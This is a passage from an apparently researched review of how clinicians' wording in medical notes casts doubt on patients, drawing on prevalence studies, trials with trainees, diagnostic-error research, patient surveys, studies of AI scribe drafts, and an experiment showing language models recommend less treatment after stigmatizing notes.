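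Small models' results can also vary widely with their settings. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* compares twelve setups on 3,643 notes, about half of them stigmatizing. The most accurate setup classified 70.2 percent of the notes correctly. It caught 94.1 percent of the stigmatizing notes but wrongly flagged more than half of the neutral ones. A smaller model given no examples caught only 2 percent of the stigmatizing notes.

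Xue, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Automated detection of stigmatizing language in Electronic Health Records (EHRs)*, got better results by first training models on related material, including hate speech. Their best model reached 89.83 percent accuracy and beat GPT-4o, although a program that labeled every note stigmatizing would have reached about 73 percent. All four tests cover stigmatizing language in general or about addiction, so they provide little evidence of how well a language model detects doubt in particular.

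### Why one study finds 71 percent and another under 1 percent

Lee and colleagues counted an admission note if it contained even one of their terms, which included everyday evidentials such as "reports" and "denies". Beach and colleagues left evidentials out and used a classifier to check the context of the remaining words.

The two studies roughly agree about the more explicit words. "Claims" appeared in 0.27 percent of the notes in Lee's study, and any word questioning the patient's sincerity, including "claims", appeared in 0.48 percent of those in Beach's. The type of note probably affects the counts too, since an admission note normally includes a full history, while Beach and colleagues also included progress notes, which often contain little history.

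Neither figure estimates how often clinicians doubt their patients. Lee's includes routine attributions, and Beach's leaves out doubt that clinicians express in other words.

### Do counting errors only shrink the gap?

Lee and colleagues think their program's mistakes are unlikely to differ by race. Beach and colleagues say the same of their classifier, and repeat the 2021 team's argument that errors that are equally common across races make a real gap look smaller than it is.

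If a program that counts expressions of doubt has the same error rates for Black and White patients, its errors make the difference between the groups look smaller. Suppose clinicians express doubt in 10 percent of notes about Black patients and 5 percent of notes about White patients, an odds ratio of 2.1. If the program counts all of these notes but also wrongly counts half of the remaining notes in each group, it will report 55 percent and 52.5 percent, and the odds ratio will fall to 1.1.

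The argument fails if neutral uses of the words are more common in one group. In the next example, clinicians doubt both groups equally but write a neutral "reports" slightly more often about Black patients.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that express doubt | 5% | 5% |
| Remaining notes with a neutral "reports" | 66% | 70% |
| Notes the program counts | 67.7% | 71.5% |

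The odds ratio is 1.20, almost the same as the 1.21 that Lee and colleagues found, even though the two groups don't differ in doubt. The program treats every "reports" the same way, so its accuracy per word is the same in both groups. It makes more errors in one group because clinicians used more neutral words in that group's notes. This doesn't prove that Lee's gap is an artifact, but a four-point difference in routine usage would be enough to produce it.

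The argument is much stronger for explicit words, because fewer of their uses are neutral. Harrigian and colleagues tested whether their classifier's internal representation of a keyword in context could predict the patient's race. It predicted race no better than simple facts such as the medical specialty and the keyword itself, which suggests that clinicians use a word like "claims" in much the same way for Black and White patients.

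String matching may even understate the racial gap for these words, judging by the labels from Harrigian and colleagues. At Hopkins, their annotators marked 51 percent of the excerpts about Black patients as disbelief, compared with 40 percent for White patients. In Boston, the figures were 54 and 47 percent. The researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions from these numbers, which do not account for specialty or illness.

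Equal accuracy across patient groups is still an assumption. Chen and colleagues compared error rates by sex, age and race, and found larger differences between groups for conventionally trained classifiers than for language models given up to 16 examples per label. Beach and colleagues used a conventionally trained classifier and considered unequal accuracy unlikely, but did not report testing for it.

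### What the robustness checks rule out

Lee and colleagues found no difference by race in their count of words such as "a" and "the". They also counted the terms relative to the length of the note, and the racial gap remained, so longer notes about Black patients cannot explain it.

Neither check accounts for what the notes are about. Two 1,500-word notes can contain "the" equally often even if one has 600 words on the patient's history and the other has 200. The note with the longer history will probably contain "reports" and "denies" more often.

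How a patient was admitted could easily cause such a difference. Doctors admitting someone from the emergency department often have to piece together the whole story from the patient. A patient who arrives for a planned operation already has a diagnosis, so the surgeon can write a short history. About 62 percent of the notes in Lee's sample concerned patients who came through the emergency department. Lee and colleagues adjusted for patient characteristics such as age and insurance, where the patient went after discharge, and whether the admission came before or after the pandemic began. They recorded the admission route but did not list it among the adjustments.

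Across their three hospitals, the share of emergency admissions rose with the share of notes about Black patients.

| Hospital | Notes about Black patients | Admitted through the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| B | 38.0% | 49.2% |
| A | 43.6% | 59.5% |
| C | 57.3% | 81.5% |

The analysis accounted for differences between hospitals, so those differences alone cannot explain the result. But if Black patients within each hospital were also more likely to arrive as emergencies, the adjusted gap partly reflects how patients were admitted. The gap was about the same size among intensive care patients, which is some evidence against this explanation, though some of them will have been there after planned surgery.

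Beach and colleagues' overall odds ratio for Black patients fell from 1.55 to 1.46 when they adjusted for age, gender, insurance and interpreter use, and to 1.29 when they also adjusted for substance use disorder, severe mental illness, department and type of clinician. Since each group of adjustments reduced the gap, factors they did not measure could reduce it further. Dementia, which they do not list among the conditions, is an obvious candidate because it is more common among older Black Americans than older White Americans and can make "poor historian" a fair description.

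Adjustment can also hide some of the bias the researchers were trying to measure. For example, a doctor who distrusts a patient may be quicker to record a substance use disorder, and adjusting for that diagnosis would remove part of the effect of that distrust. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.29.

### Which doctor wrote the note

In the 2021 clinic study, almost four fifths of the racial gap in evidentials disappeared once the researchers accounted for which physician wrote each note.

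Suppose Dr. Ames writes ten evidentials in every note and Dr. Burke writes five, whatever the patient's race. Dr. Ames has 90 Black patients and 10 White patients, and Dr. Burke has 50 of each. Notes about Black patients will then average 8.2 evidentials and notes about White patients 5.8, though neither doctor writes differently about the two groups. Comparing Black and White patients of the same doctor would show no gap. In the clinic study, a gap of 0.32 evidentials per note remained in this comparison, and only that part suggests that individual doctors wrote differently about Black and White patients.

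The researchers acknowledge that the rest may reflect the habits of doctors who see more Black patients. But they suggest that racial bias may have created those habits, which then affected the doctors' notes about everyone. This is possible, but the researchers couldn't test it because they had no information about the doctors' race, gender or level of training.

Training is a simpler explanation for the gap between notes about Black and White patients. Students and residents learn to write evidentials such as "reports" and "denies" from their teachers, and in Beach's later study trainees wrote a larger share of the notes about Black patients than about White patients. If the same was true in the 2021 clinic, and trainees there used more evidentials than senior doctors, much of the gap would come from differences in who wrote the notes.

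The researchers also point out that, whatever the cause, notes about Black patients contain more evidential and judgment words. That is a fair point about what later readers see, but it isn't evidence that a given doctor believes Black patients less.

The larger studies do not settle the matter. Beach and colleagues grouped notes by pairs of patient and clinician, which accounts for repeated notes but not for differences between clinicians. Some of the gap they found may therefore come from clinicians' habits, although adjusting for department and type of clinician should have removed part of that effect. Lee and colleagues did account for each clinician's general tendency to use the words. But half of their 1,249 clinicians had nine notes or fewer, which is little evidence of a habit. They also identified clinicians by who signed the note, and in a teaching hospital someone else may have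 written most of it.

### Copied text and missing information

Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians enter only 18 percent of inpatient progress notes by hand and copy or import most of the rest. If one doctor writes "poor historian" and colleagues copy it into ten later notes, a program counts eleven notes that undermine the patient's credibility, though only one person made the judgment. Such a count is a good measure of how often readers meet the phrase, but not of how many clinicians doubted the patient.

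Copying text from older notes widens the racial gap only if clinicians do it more for one group, or copy doubtful phrases more readily. None of the three main studies measured either. Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by using only the first admission note from each hospital stay, although a doctor can still copy from an earlier stay. The 2021 team checked that the clinic's standard templates did not contain the words they counted, but did not look for copied text.

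The studies also lack information about patients' finances and education. The 2021 study measured neither. Lee and colleagues adjusted for insurance, but about 45 percent of their notes concerned patients on Medicare, which covers nearly all Americans over 65, rich or poor. They also grouped patients who paid for their own care with those who had private insurance. This may hide one of the most important differences, because uninsured patients had the highest rate of doubt markers of any insurance group in the Boston intensive care notes.

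## Do the words change how patients are treated?

Doctors and medical students who read a disparaging note think less of the patient, and in two randomized trials they also chose weaker treatment. But the notes in those trials mixed doubt with blame and labels, and no published trial appears to have tested evidentials, judgment words or quotation marks on their own. In hospitals, stigmatizing language is associated with more diagnostic errors and more patients leaving early, but those studies can't show that the wording caused either.

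### One patient, two notes

The best-known experiment comes from the Johns Hopkins group that later counted credibility language. In 2018 Anna Goddu, then a medical student, Beach, Saha and colleagues published a trial with 413 medical students and residents (doctors still in training) at one academic medical center. Software randomly assigned each participant to read one of two notes about the same invented patient. Medical Xpress' *Words matter* (2018) describes the patient, Mr. R., as a 28-year-old African American man who has sickle cell disease and uses a wheelchair. He comes to the emergency department (ED) with a vaso-occlusive crisis, an attack of severe pain common in the disease.

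The researchers wrote the stigmatizing note using phrases from real records at their center, and wrote a neutral note with the same medical content. The notes differed in about 20 places. The table shows seven of these differences, which appear in Medical Xpress, Thompson's training slides *Words Matter* (2023), and *Beyond Words*.

| Subject | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on arrival | "with 10/10 pain" | "stating he has 10/10 pain" |
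| Past crises | 8 to 10 a year, which typically require opioids | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |
| Drugs at home | "not alleviated by his home pain medication regimen" | not helped by the narcotics "he says he has already taken" |
| The day before | spent the afternoon with friends | "hanging out with friends outside McDonald's" |
| Appearance | "in obvious distress" | "appears to be in distress" |
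| Girlfriend | "by his side but will need to go home soon" | "lying on the bed with shoes on", asks for a bus token |
| Oxygen and pain | "not tolerating the oxygen mask and still has 10/10 pain" | "refuses to wear his oxygen mask", "insisting" that his pain is "still a 10" |

The words "stating", "he says", "appears to be" and "insisting", and the quotation marks around "still a 10", bear on whether to believe Mr. R. The other changes portray him as dependent on drugs, poor or uncooperative.

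Participants then answered seven questions about Mr. R. Scores could range from 7 to 35, with higher scores meaning more positive attitudes. The average was 25.1 after the neutral note and 20.3 after the stigmatizing one.

Residents also chose his pain treatment. They first picked a drug and dose, from ketorolac, a painkiller that is not an opioid, up to a large dose of the opioid hydromorphone. Then they read a nurse's note from an hour later and decided what to do next, for example whether to raise the dose or tell him it was too early for more opioids. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from 2 to 7. Residents averaged 5.3 after the neutral note and 4.7 after the stigmatizing one, about what would happen if six in ten of them had chosen one step less on one of the two questions. (The paper's abstract first gave these averages as 6.22 and 5.56, which the journal corrected.)

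The participants also judged how the doctor who supposedly wrote the note felt about Mr. R. Of those who read the neutral version, 88 percent thought the doctor's attitude was neutral or positive, compared with 45 percent of those who read the stigmatizing one. Readers who sensed a negative attitude often pointed to "narcotic dependent", "in our ED frequently", and the girlfriend's shoes and bus token, none of which is an evidential or judgment word. People don't always notice what influences them, so "stating" and "insisting" may still have had an effect, but the labels and the hints of poverty seem more likely to explain most of the gap.

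Some readers thought that quoting Mr. R. showed empathy, while others thought the quotations signaled low social status or implied that he was making up his history. These comments are the experiment's only evidence about quotation marks specifically, and they do not measure an effect on treatment.

The neutral note also describes Mr. R. as "in obvious distress," an examination finding that gives a doctor a better medical reason to treat pain aggressively than "appears to be in distress" does. Readers who found that note fair mentioned "obvious distress" and the girlfriend at his side, so part of the gap could come from sympathetic wording that raised the neutral note's scores. Mr. R. is Black in both versions, so the experiment cannot show whether the same words do more harm to a Black patient than to a White one. The researchers acknowledge that they put more stigmatizing language into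 one note than a typical note contains, and that they did not set out to learn which kind of language mattered most.

### Trials with other patients

*Transmission of Bias in the Medical Record* describes a smaller trial with 75 trainees in physical medicine and rehabilitation. Those who read a stigmatizing case description scored 4.8 points lower on a scale of attitudes toward the patient than those who read a neutral one. The two groups did not differ in their attitudes toward disability, so a note may worsen a reader's view of one person without changing the reader's view of a group.

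Treatment choices also got slightly worse in a trial about opioid withdrawal. Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, gave 366 medical students at three Chicago-area schools a neutral or a stigmatizing version of a case and asked them two multiple-choice questions about treatment. The 191 students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment plans than the others. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 3 percent of trials. The version a student read accounted for only 1.3 percent of the variation in their answers.

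The amount of teaching students had received about substance use accounted for more, 3.3 percent. Sheth and colleagues did not assign the teaching at random, so students who were already interested may have sought out more. Students with more teaching chose better treatment but did not have better attitudes toward patients with substance use disorders. This suggests that knowing the right treatment can help a patient even when the doctor's opinion of the patient stays the same.

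The closest thing to a test of doubt alone concerns spoken handoffs, the summaries that doctors give to colleagues who take over their patients. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) started with six real handoffs about Black patients. Two contained stereotypes, two blame and two doubt. The researchers wrote a neutral version of each and recorded both versions. Each of 169 residents and medical students heard handoffs about three patients, with the biased or neutral version of each chosen at random.

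One of the doubtful handoffs concerned a 62-year-old man with 10 out of 10 pain from bunions. In the biased version, the doctor has told the nurse not to page anyone about the pain, says that tapping the bunion doesn't hurt if the man is looking away, and adds, "Literally, don't do anything for that." In the neutral version, the doctor doesn't expect bunions to be that painful but has ordered Tylenol and a lidocaine patch to see if they help. Listeners' attitudes averaged 25.9 after the biased version and 28.2 after the neutral one, on a scale from 9 to 45. The other doubtful handoff concerned a 14-year-old boy whose chest tightness could have been a severe allergic reaction or anxiety. Listeners' attitudes were about the same after both versions (25.3 for the biased one and 25.4 for the neutral one, on a scale from 8 to 40).

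Even the bunion result doesn't show the effect of disbelief alone. The tapping test is some evidence that the pain was milder than the man said, and a listener could reasonably take it into account. The neutral version also expresses some doubt, but it politely gives the reason, much as Isaac and Enos advised for notes about abused patients. The trial therefore compares contemptuous doubt with polite doubt more than it compares doubt with belief.

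The doubtful wording did not make listeners forget the medical facts. They answered a question about the patient correctly 98 percent of the time after the doubtful versions and 93 percent after the neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The blaming versions seemed to distract them, since only 77 percent of answers after those were correct. Wesevich and colleagues did not ask how listeners would treat the patients.

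### No trial of the words alone

Thompson describes a 2010 trial that tested the effect of a single phrase. Participants read about either "a substance abuser" or someone "having a substance use disorder". Those who read "abuser" were more inclined to hold the person responsible and to think punishment was justified.

Nobody appears to have published a similar trial that compares "claims" with "reports", or a "headache" in quotation marks with a headache. Mahr and Csibra's participants believed second-hand statements less, but those were everyday remarks from unnamed sources, and nobody had to choose a treatment. The 2018 experiment therefore does not show how "the patient reports" affects care, although that is the kind of wording behind most of the 71 percent of admission notes that Lee and colleagues flagged. The evidence is slightly stronger for words like "insists", which did appear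 in the 2018 note, but that note also described Mr. R. as "narcotic dependent".

### Diagnostic errors

Readers in these experiments never met the patient, whereas a doctor treating a patient can ask questions and examine them. Studies of hospital records cover real care, but the wording isn't randomly assigned, so it is hard to separate its effect from the effect of whatever led someone to write it.

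*Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (Brooks, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,347 admissions at 29 hospitals in 2019. All of the patients died or moved to intensive care within 48 hours. Reviewers found diagnostic errors, meaning missed chances to make a correct or timely diagnosis, in 23.2 percent of cases and stigmatizing language in 5.1 percent. They counted language as stigmatizing if it questioned the patient's credibility, stereotyped the patient by race or social class, expressed disapproval or described the patient as difficult.

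According to The Hospitalist, stigmatizing language appeared in the records of 8.2 percent of patients with a diagnostic error and 4.1 percent of those without one. Its commentator says such language was associated with roughly double the risk of error after adjustment for factors like race, but "double" fits the odds better than the risk. The percentages imply that about 38 percent of patients with stigmatizing language in their records had an error, compared with about 22 percent of the others, which is 1.7 times the risk before any adjustment.

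Brooks and colleagues also looked at particular steps in the diagnostic process. After adjustment, stigmatizing language was associated with delays in care when the patient first arrived (odds ratio 1.9, interval 1.3 to 2.9) and with problems communicating with patients and caregivers (odds ratio 3.8, interval 1.2 to 12.0). The second interval is so wide that the size of that link is very uncertain. They also used a one-sided test, which looks for a link only in the expected direction and makes statistical significance easier to reach.

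One case shows how disbelief can harm a patient. Kusterbeck reports that a young man came to a hospital with numbness and weakness in his limbs. The chart described yelling, aggression and frequent requests for narcotics, and a clinician wrote that his condition was "most likely due to malingering". He had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that causes spreading paralysis. The diagnosis came late, and he died when his breathing muscles failed. But the clinician had already reached the wrong conclusion, and would probably have made the same mistake without writing "malingering". The word itself did harm only if it kept a later reader from reconsidering the diagnosis.

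Stigmatizing language may simply be a marker of bias that distorts the writer's own reasoning, or it may pass that bias on to colleagues. Katie Brooks, who led the study, told Kusterbeck that it is unclear which happens more often. A third possibility is that neither the words nor the bias caused the extra errors. A patient who is agitated, intoxicated or unable to explain what happened is harder to diagnose, and the same behavior leads clinicians to write irritated notes. Clinicians can also write such notes after the error, for instance when a patient gets angry because nobody has found the problem.

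Reviewers judged both the errors and the language, which could also have inflated the link, since reading stigmatizing language may make a reviewer more likely to conclude that the doctor missed something. The 131 patients with stigmatizing language in their notes were a mixed group, so the overall result doesn't show the effect of notes that questioned credibility.

### Opioids and early departures

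*Using natural language processing to detect stigmatizing provider language*, a doctoral dissertation (Walker, 2024), examined pain treatment, where disbelief ought to do the most harm. It used the same 11,630 Boston intensive care patients and the same doubt markers as the study that found no clear racial gap. How often doubt markers appeared in a patient's notes was not significantly associated with the average daily opioid dose that doctors prescribed or that the patient received. The same was true of stigmatizing labels.

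This result conflicts with the 2018 experiment less than it seems to. Intensive care doctors also use opioids to sedate patients, and an average over a whole stay can hide a few hours when somebody withheld a dose. Drug charts for one kind of pain, such as sickle cell crises, would allow a fairer test. Still, this is the only direct test here of doubt words against real opioid doses, and it found no link between them.

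Walker did find that patients with more doubt markers were more likely to leave the hospital against medical advice. For each additional doubt marker per note, the adjusted odds of leaving early were 7.10 times as high (interval 2.08 to 24.29). But a difference of one marker per note is unrealistic, since patients averaged 0.004 per note and only 6.6 percent had any. If the relationship holds at lower levels, a patient with a doubt marker in one note out of ten would have about 1.2 times the odds of a patient with none.

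The link could also run the other way, with a patient's wish to go home prompting the words that count as doubt. Walker's annotators counted "insisting on making phone calls" as doubt, so "insisting on leaving" could easily count too. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Stigmatizing Language Patterns in Self Directed Discharges* likewise suggests that the language in such notes may reflect the tension of the encounter. Walker did not track which came first and says the study cannot establish cause.

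A smaller study, *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes*, found no link between stigmatizing language and how patients were treated in 221 hospital encounters. Encounters with and without such language had similar rates of starting medication for opioid addiction, leaving against advice and returning within 30 days, and similar costs. The sample was too small to detect anything but a large difference, and most of the stigmatizing language was the word "abuse", which has little to do with whether clinicians believed the patient.

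### Patients who read their notes

A note can also affect care by alienating the patient who reads it. In *Words Matter*, Fernández, Fossa and colleagues (2021) analyzed a 2017 survey of patients at health systems in Boston, Seattle and rural Pennsylvania that already shared notes online. Of 22,959 patients who had read at least one note, 2,411 (10.5 percent) had felt judged or offended by something they read. The question covered every note they had ever read, so the share of notes that offend is probably much lower. About a fifth of the patients contacted responded.

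Most of the offended patients explained why, and the researchers gave each comment one main theme. Errors and surprises came first (715 patients), followed by labels such as "obese" and "elderly" (661) and disrespect (653). Disbelief had no category of its own, and patients who felt that a clinician had not believed their symptoms, particularly pain, were counted under disrespect. The closest categories within that theme cover 299 patients who felt unheard or misquoted and 251 who objected to clinical language and conventions. Together, these patients make up about 2.4 percent of everyone who had read a note, and many of them were not complaining about disbelief. Some patients may also have mentioned disbelief in comments filed under another theme.

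"Denies" and "claims" both drew complaints. One patient objected to a note that said the patient denied tingling and weakness: "I did not deny these things. I said I didn't feel them." Another thought the whole convention made patients' reports sound slightly unreliable, because doctors treat them as "subjective." Anspach makes a similar criticism. Other patients excused such phrases as the language that doctors learn.

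Patients also read doubt into wording that expressed none. One took the diagnosis "pseudo-claudication", a neurological condition, to mean that the clinician thought the symptoms were fake. Fernández and colleagues could not match comments to particular notes, so they couldn't check how often patients who felt disbelieved had read a note that really expressed doubt.

Slightly more Black patients than White patients had felt judged or offended (11.9 percent versus 10.0 percent). Only 570 respondents were Black, and the survey did not ask about discrimination, so it is weak evidence that Black patients mind their notes no more than White patients do. Other gaps were wider. The rate was 4.9 percent for Asian patients and 17.7 percent for those who described their race as "other". It was 12.6 percent for women and 6.8 percent for men, and 22.8 percent for patients unable to work, compared with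 9.6 percent for those with jobs.

Some patients disengage after reading a note. One respondent was embarrassed to see the word "obese" and stopped reading notes altogether. *Boston University's Among Pregnant Patients With Substance Use Disorder, Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a survey of women with a history of addiction and pregnancy, in which stigmatizing notes made them less willing to engage in care. The survey relied on the women's reports of their willingness and did not track whether they missed appointments.

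## What happens when AI systems write and read the notes?

In a comparison of 66,297 sections of clinical notes, AI drafts contained slightly fewer stigmatizing terms than the versions clinicians signed, mainly because clinicians added "states" and "apparently". In an experiment with four invented patients, all nine language models tended to choose less treatment when the note they read contained doubting, blaming or insulting language.

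### How an AI scribe words a note

An ambient AI scribe records a consultation and transcribes it. A language model then turns the transcript into a clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. England's National Health Service has approved 19 suppliers, according to Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record*. In the United States, these tools fall outside the definition of a medical device and get limited review from the Food and Drug Administration.

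Patients talk in the first person, so the software has to turn "my head hurts" into "has a headache", "reports a headache" or "complains of headache". Clinicians used to make that choice, but one who is short of time can now sign whatever the software produced, and the choice of word may not reflect anyone's opinion of the patient.

In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists in Dubai tried a scribe with trained simulated patients. One psychiatrist asked a patient "could you hear any voices", and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist was pleased with the translation. Bokhari and colleagues worry that such a phrase implies the clinician explicitly checked for a symptom, when the clinician may have asked a different question or none at all. People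 can also hallucinate music or footsteps, so a patient who says no to voices hasn't ruled out every auditory hallucination.

The scribe also added the word "denied". Neither the question nor the psychiatrist's later comments suggest any doubt about the answer, and the software presumably used the word because it is common in clinicians' notes.

The same scribe marked topics the psychiatrist had skipped, such as the patient's forensic history, as not assessed. When a note does this, readers can be surer that "denies" means the patient was asked and said no.

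The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that software that mislabels speakers can turn a clinician's question into a fact the patient reported. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* had seen drafts that assigned a spouse's transplant status to the patient. Mistakes like these could later damage the patient's credibility. If a draft wrongly records that a man drinks every night, and he tells the next doctor that he doesn't drink, his statement will conflict with his record.

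Scribe software also makes the opposite mistake, presenting a patient's account as something the clinician observed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some were telephone calls, in which no physical examination was possible, but two of the scribes wrote up the patient's history as an examination. In one call the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Readers of that note wouldn't doubt the patient, but they also wouldn't know that no clinician had seen the rash.

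Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3 percent of the 565 notes. They used AI models to judge the errors, and on a sample of the notes the figure ranged from 28 to 97 percent depending on how strict the judging was.

### What clinicians add to the drafts

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, studied the outpatient clinics of the University of California, Irvine, which piloted two commercial AI scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025. They paired each section a scribe drafted, such as the history or the assessment and plan, with the version the clinician signed, then used a program to search both for 251 terms from published lists of stigmatizing language.

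At least one term appeared in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the signed sections. Clinicians added terms to 4,074 sections whose drafts had none, and removed every term from 2,371. The table shows how often some of the terms appeared.

| Term | AI drafts | Signed sections |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| unsure | 1,841 | 1,594 |
| failure | 1,507 | 1,663 |
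| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| apparently | 38 at most | 1,148 |
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 |

The most common term, "control", accounts for more than a third of all mentions in the drafts. It can be stigmatizing, as in a patient who "can't control" his eating, but clinicians also write about blood pressure control and birth control. "Failure" probably often refers to heart failure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts terms without capturing the context, so the totals overstate the stigma in both versions.

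The word "control" doesn't explain why the signed sections contain more terms than the drafts, because clinicians used it less than the software did. The number of mentions rises by 16 percent from draft to signed version when "control" is included and by 29 percent when it is excluded.

"States" and "apparently" account for about three quarters of the net increase. Clinicians added "states" 1,176 times and "apparently" 853 times, more than any other terms. Both are judgment words on the 2021 clinic study's list, though other researchers treat "states" as neutral. "Apparently" suggests more doubt, but it can refer to something other than the patient's account, as when a clinician writes that the pharmacy had apparently run out of a drug. Clinicians rarely added terms that plainly question credibility, such as "unreliable" (13 times), "adamant" (12) and "poor historian" (11).

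So the study is good evidence that clinicians added distancing words to drafts that lacked them, and much weaker evidence that they added stigmatizing language. A companion study suggests that they also add hedges. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "likely" and "maybe" in 62,811 sections from the same health system. In the passages they reworded, clinicians introduced hedges into 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedges from 3,135. The most common swap changed "likely" to "possibly". Most of these words concern diagnoses, where the patient's honesty isn't at issue. Clinicians may write "states" for the same reason they write "possibly", because they don't want to vouch for more than they know.

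The drafts still contained credibility language. "Believes", which can cast doubt on a patient's competence, appeared almost ten times as often as "states". The word is fair when a patient offers a theory, such as that a new pillow caused her headache, but unfair when she reports something she experienced, such as the headache starting yesterday. The counts don't distinguish these uses.

The study also didn't compare patients by race, or scribe-assisted notes with notes that clinicians wrote unaided. "Reports" and "denies" are missing from the most frequent terms in both versions, so they must not have been on the study's word list. The study therefore can't show whether scribes write the most common evidentials more often than clinicians do.

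AI drafts will make future counts of words like "denies" harder to interpret. If an AI scribe writes "denies" for every patient who answers no, the word will not be evidence of what the clinician thinks. A scribe that words every patient's history the same way might even narrow the racial gap in evidentials without changing how much clinicians believe their patients. The notes in the two largest studies were written before the Irvine pilot or around the time it began, so AI scribes probably had little effect on the results.

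### Four patients, each described two ways

Language models can also summarize a patient's record or suggest treatment, and both tasks require reading what clinicians wrote. Huang and colleagues, a Johns Hopkins team that includes Beach and Saha, tested whether the wording of these notes affects what models recommend. They used nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 3.5.

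The researchers wrote neutral notes about four patients, one each with sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no scan or blood test confirms). For each note, they prepared 21 stigmatizing substitutions: seven that expressed doubt, seven that blamed the patient and seven that maligned the patient's character. A note could contain from one to all 21 substitutions. The sickle cell case is a version of the 2018 note about Mr. R. and includes the girlfriend's bus token.

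Each model chose one of four treatment plans. The plan the researchers considered most dismissive scored 0, the two in the middle scored 50, and the most comprehensive scored 100.

| Patient | Neutral wording | Doubtful wording | Plan that scored 0 | Plan that scored 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | Ketorolac, which is not an opioid | Hydromorphone, 4 mg |
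| Obesity and knee pain | "symptoms have not improved" | "claims that his symptoms have not improved" | Continue as before | MRI scan and referral to a surgeon |
| Cirrhosis | "has remained abstinent from alcohol" | "claims to have remained abstinent from alcohol" | Stress the importance of adherence | Also treat the swelling in hospital and refer for a transplant evaluation |
| Fibromyalgia | "relates that the pain has significantly impacted his ability to work" | "claims that the pain has significantly impacted his ability to work" | Stress the importance of adherence | Also offer the drug pregabalin and complete forms for changes at work |

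All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after the stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing sentence significantly lowered the scores, and additional ones lowered them further. Sentences expressing doubt lowered the scores more than those expressing blame or insult.

The models also filled in a questionnaire for clinicians about attitudes toward a patient, with questions about how much they respected the patient and how likely the patient was to exaggerate discomfort, among others. The answers became more negative for every model and condition. Here blame had the largest effect and doubt the smallest. That contrast makes sense if a model uses the patient's account as evidence. Doubt about the pain weakens the case for treating it, while a missed appointment makes a patient look less likable without making the pain less real.

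Research on the internal workings of language models partly explains how one word can matter. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, gave models pairs of clinical statements such as "is consistent with" and "may be consistent with". The models' internal activity differed between the two, and the difference followed a pattern across their layers. However, these hedges concern diagnoses rather than patients' reports, and a change in internal activity does not necessarily change a model's decision.

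Fibromyalgia showed the largest drop in treatment scores and sickle cell disease the smallest. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model has little evidence besides the patient's word in fibromyalgia, whereas standard pain protocols may protect patients with sickle cell disease. Another possible explanation for the sickle cell result is that the models' training data included the published 2018 study, which would have taught them what the note about Mr. R. was meant to demonstrate.

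### Wording against race

Huang and colleagues made 128 versions of every note, varying the patient's name, age, gender and race. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so their notes varied sexual orientation instead of race. These details affected the models' answers far less than the stigmatizing language did. Part of the difference may come from how much text changed, since changing a patient's race alters a word or two, while the most stigmatizing notes had 21 altered passages.

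The result is somewhat reassuring about race, since the models gave similar answers about Black and White patients with the same note. In real records, however, notes about Black patients more often contain language that undermines their credibility. A model whose recommendations are unaffected by race but influenced by words like "claims" and "poor historian" could still recommend less care for Black patients on average. A fairness test that only swaps the patient's race would not detect this disparity.

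### Did only the wording change?

Huang and colleagues say that the substitutions altered only the subjective framing and kept objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results identical. The numbers did stay the same, but some substitutions changed the information. In the neutral cirrhosis note, the doctor states the patient's abstinence as fact, while in the other version the doctor reports it as the patient's claim and seems to doubt it. Abstinence matters a great deal in liver transplant decisions, so a careful human reader might also respond differently to the two versions. Similarly, the knee examination changes from movement "limited by discomfort" to "poor effort", which are different clinical findings.

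The experiment measures how far models defer to the note's author as well as how prone they are to prejudice. Deference doesn't excuse the models, because a model that acts on a doctor's unfounded doubt passes on the mistake, as a trusting colleague would.

The doubtful versions also mix different kinds of wording, using "claims" and "insists" alongside "says", "states" and "reportedly". The neutral fibromyalgia note contains an evidential too, "relates". So this experiment, like those with human readers, can't show the effect of merely writing "reports" where the note could have stated a fact.

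The scoring is questionable because it treats more care as better care. An MRI scan and a surgical referral after three months of knee pain are not obviously better than continuing with physical therapy. In the sickle cell case, the patient is asleep but easily woken when the second note begins, which might make a cautious doctor hesitate to give the largest opioid dose. If the wording pushes a model away from an unnecessary scan, the patient may be no worse off. But a recommendation that depends on whether the doctor wrote "claims" is unreliable, whichever plan is best.

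The study also used only four invented patients. The 128 versions of each note repeat the same story with different demographic details, so they are much weaker evidence than 128 different patients would be. With so many queries, even a small effect from a single sentence could be statistically significant. Real records are longer and messier, and a phrase that casts doubt on the patient would appear among years of other notes.

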